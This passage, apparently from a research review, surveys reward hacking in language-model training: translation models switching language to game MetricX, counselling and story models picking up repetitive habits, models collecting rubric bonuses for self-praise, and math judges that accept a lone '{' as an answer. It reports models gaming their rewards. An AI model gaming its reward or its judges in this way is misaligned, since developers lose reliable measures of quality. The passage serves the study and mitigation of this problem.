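They trained LLaMAX, an open multilingual model with 8 billion parameters, with and without these checks. In the table, spBLEU is a version of BLEU adapted to many languages, and XCOMET gives the lowest score to translations in the wrong language. The average reference translation is 62 tokens long.

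| Training reward | Wrong language | Average tokens | spBLEU | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| MetricX alone | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| MetricX and both checks | 4.4% | 65 | 18.1 | 70.3 |

When trained on MetricX alone, the model almost completely stopped writing in the requested language. The language check fixed this, but the model then added content that wasn't in the source. This version scored slightly higher on XCOMET than the one with both checks, but lower on spBLEU than the original model. A developer who relied on XCOMET would probably have left out the word-matching check.

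Native speakers compared the fully repaired model with the original in two language pairs. From Azerbaijani into Portuguese, they preferred the repaired model's translation in 42% of cases, the original's in 24%, and neither in 34%. From English into Kannada, the figures were 51%, 10% and 39%. If ties count as half a win, the repaired model's win rates are 59% and about 70%. Training with the repaired reward therefore improved translations in both pairs, according to the raters. They did not rate the version with only the language check, so the study has no human evidence for the effect of word matching by itself.

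### Penalties discovered during training

Liu and colleagues had to find the failures themselves. Dynalize, a method from Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, has a language model look for them while training runs. Every five steps, GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent outputs with their reward-model scores. It looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to encourage, and can add one description to a list of penalties. A smaller judge checks every new output against the list, and the reward becomes

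reward-model score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply.

A penalty leaves the list when the model no longer triggers it.

The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reply to counselling clients and, separately, to write short stories. They used reward models trained on choices made by clinical psychologists and by readers. Without penalties, about 60% of the counselling replies ended up starting with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". Either habit might be harmless in a single output, but a reward model that scores one output at a time can't detect repetition across outputs.

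LLM judges then scored checkpoints on MindEval, a test of mental health conversations, and on a creative writing benchmark. "End" is the average over the last quarter of training.

| Reward | MindEval, peak | MindEval, end | Stories, peak | Stories, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

The reward model gave higher scores to the runs without penalties, although the benchmarks put them lower.

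No psychologist or reader compared the final outputs. GLM 5.2 judged the main MindEval results and also wrote the penalties, so its biases could affect both the training and the scores. Baldo and colleagues repeated the scoring with two other judges, which also favoured Dynalize, so GLM's biases alone don't explain the result. But half of the improvement at the end of training came from one of MindEval's five categories, which rewards natural replies without repeated phrases or templates, and this is close to what the penalties target. Human ratings would show whether those habits matter as much to clients or psychologists as they do in the benchmark's scoring.

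The researchers also tried to repair the reward model directly. They added about 15,000 pairs in which the worse reply showed one of the discovered habits, and retrained it. Its accuracy on held-out human choices rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained a counsellor on the new reward model, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, and most of the habits that appeared were new.

### Stronger judges and better rubrics

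Many developers now train on rubrics, lists of criteria that an LLM judge applies to each answer. A rubric makes the reward easier to inspect, but both the judge and the criteria can be wrong.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studied judging errors by adding a known one to the reward. The reward was the judge's normal score, plus half a point if the answer had a chosen feature, such as praising itself or using particular words. In six of eight settings, a 4-billion-parameter model learned to collect the bonus while its normal score levelled off or fell. The model usually started doing this earlier when the feature was already common in good answers, perhaps because training reinforced the feature along with the quality of the answers.

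The damage showed up on one benchmark but not on another. Training without a bonus raised the score on IFBench, a test of instruction following, from 31.7 to 33.3, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 23.7. But on Arena-Hard, which is scored by an LLM judge, the self-praising model scored 10.5 and the model trained without a bonus scored 8.5. Relying only on an LLM-judged benchmark could therefore have hidden the problem completely. The study's main quality measure was also an LLM judge, the same one used in training but with the bonus removed.

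Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads training logs and estimates when this behaviour begins. Its estimates were off by 20 steps on average across the six runs, while simpler monitors that looked at each step separately missed the behaviour in three runs. The agent only detects the problem, so developers still have to fix the reward.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compares training with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, on medical and science questions. A panel of three leading models checked the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied. On medical questions, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. Typical mistakes were accepting an answer that met only half of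 a two-part criterion, or crediting a claim that the answer only implied.

The stronger judge did not correct flaws in the rubrics themselves. The panel preferred the trained medical model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it compared overall quality without them. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and only 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content.

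LLM judges often favour longer answers, so their preference for the shorter ones here makes the result more credible. But the study did not have people compare the two models, and the panel's two verdicts can't both be good guides to what readers want. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries to make rubrics harder to exploit by leaving out random criteria at each training step. It checks the result with a stronger judge from another model family, though the paper says this judge is not ground truth. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts.

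### Knowing when to stop

The older remedy is to limit how much training can change a model, either with a KL penalty or by stopping early. Evidence comes from OpenAI's summarisation project, where people preferred summaries from models whose training stopped well before the reward model became misleading.

A KL penalty doesn't show where that point is. Liu and colleagues used a small one, and the model trained on MetricX alone still wrote 92% of its translations in the wrong language. Baldo and colleagues also used a KL constraint, and quality still declined in the runs without other penalties. Stronger constraints might have prevented these failures, but could also have reduced the improvement.

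Early stopping at the best checkpoint would have cut the counselling model's final deficit to Dynalize on MindEval from 0.45 points to 0.15. But to find that checkpoint, a developer has to score all of them on some measure of quality, and that measure then becomes a selection target too.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that needs no outside judge. They show the model the rubric and have it write answers, then calculate how probable those answers are with and without the rubric in the prompt. For an answer y, the signal is

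log P(y | question) − log P(y | question, rubric),

divided by the answer's length and averaged over many answers. It approaches 0 as the model learns to write the same way without seeing the rubric. In all four main runs, the signal peaked within 100 training steps of the panel's score, while the training judge's score kept rising until the end or close to it.

The panel used the same rubrics to score this test. The signal can therefore help a developer stop training when a weak judge becomes misleading, but it does not protect against a bad rubric. With the stronger judge, the signal kept improving until the end of training, even though the panel preferred the untrained model when it judged without the rubrics.

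### Predicting the first loophole

Finding flaws in a metric before training would take less work than repairing the model afterwards. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied judges that compare a model's answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one. Some of these judges accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer.

The researchers predicted that a model would first exploit the flaw with the highest exposure, which is

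responses per step × how often the model writes the pattern × how often the judge wrongly accepts it.

With 256 responses per step, a pattern that the model writes 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. A pattern that the model writes 0.5% of the time earns about 1.2, even if the judge accepts it 90% of the time. Training should therefore reinforce the more common pattern sooner.

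A model exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the prediction was right in all 12. Predictions based only on the judge's acceptance rate were right in six of those runs, and predictions based only on the model's own habits were right in two. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not reliably predict whether models would exploit it. Of two related judges, models exploited the more accurate one in all three runs on hard problems and the other in only one.

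A rule-based checker measured correctness, which is stronger evidence than another LLM judge's scores. But the researchers had first trained the models to occasionally write the faulty patterns, and models without this training exploited nothing within 300 steps. The method also requires a list of possible flaws, which is much easier to write for mathematics answers than for stories or translations.

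Other loopholes remain after the first is known. In each of four runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern and the model exploited another. Exposure predicted the new pattern in three of the four runs. The retrained reward model in the Dynalize study failed in a similar way, with new habits replacing most of the old ones.

### What the tests measured

If a remedy has been checked only by a judge related to the one used in training, it may have moved the model towards outputs that both judges wrongly rate highly. The table compares the evidence for the remedies that were tested when they were proposed.

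| Remedy | Main check on quality | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging ranks across metrics | Human error marking | With and without the remedy |
| Pairwise selection at WMT26 | Human scores of other systems' translations | None of the selected translations |
| Repaired translation reward | Overlap and learned metrics, LLM judge, human choices | With the original model, in two language pairs |
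| Evolving penalties | LLM judges | None |
| Stronger rubric judge | Panel of LLM judges | None |
| Stopping signal | The same panel | None |
| Loophole prediction | Rule-based answer checker | None |

Only Kovacs and colleagues had people compare outputs selected by one metric with outputs selected by several, using the same model and candidates. Their result applies to selection, which doesn't change the model's weights. The missing experiment for training is a blind comparison of three versions of a model: one trained on the ordinary reward, one trained on the repaired reward, and the model before either training. It would show whether the repair helps and whether training improves the outputs at all.
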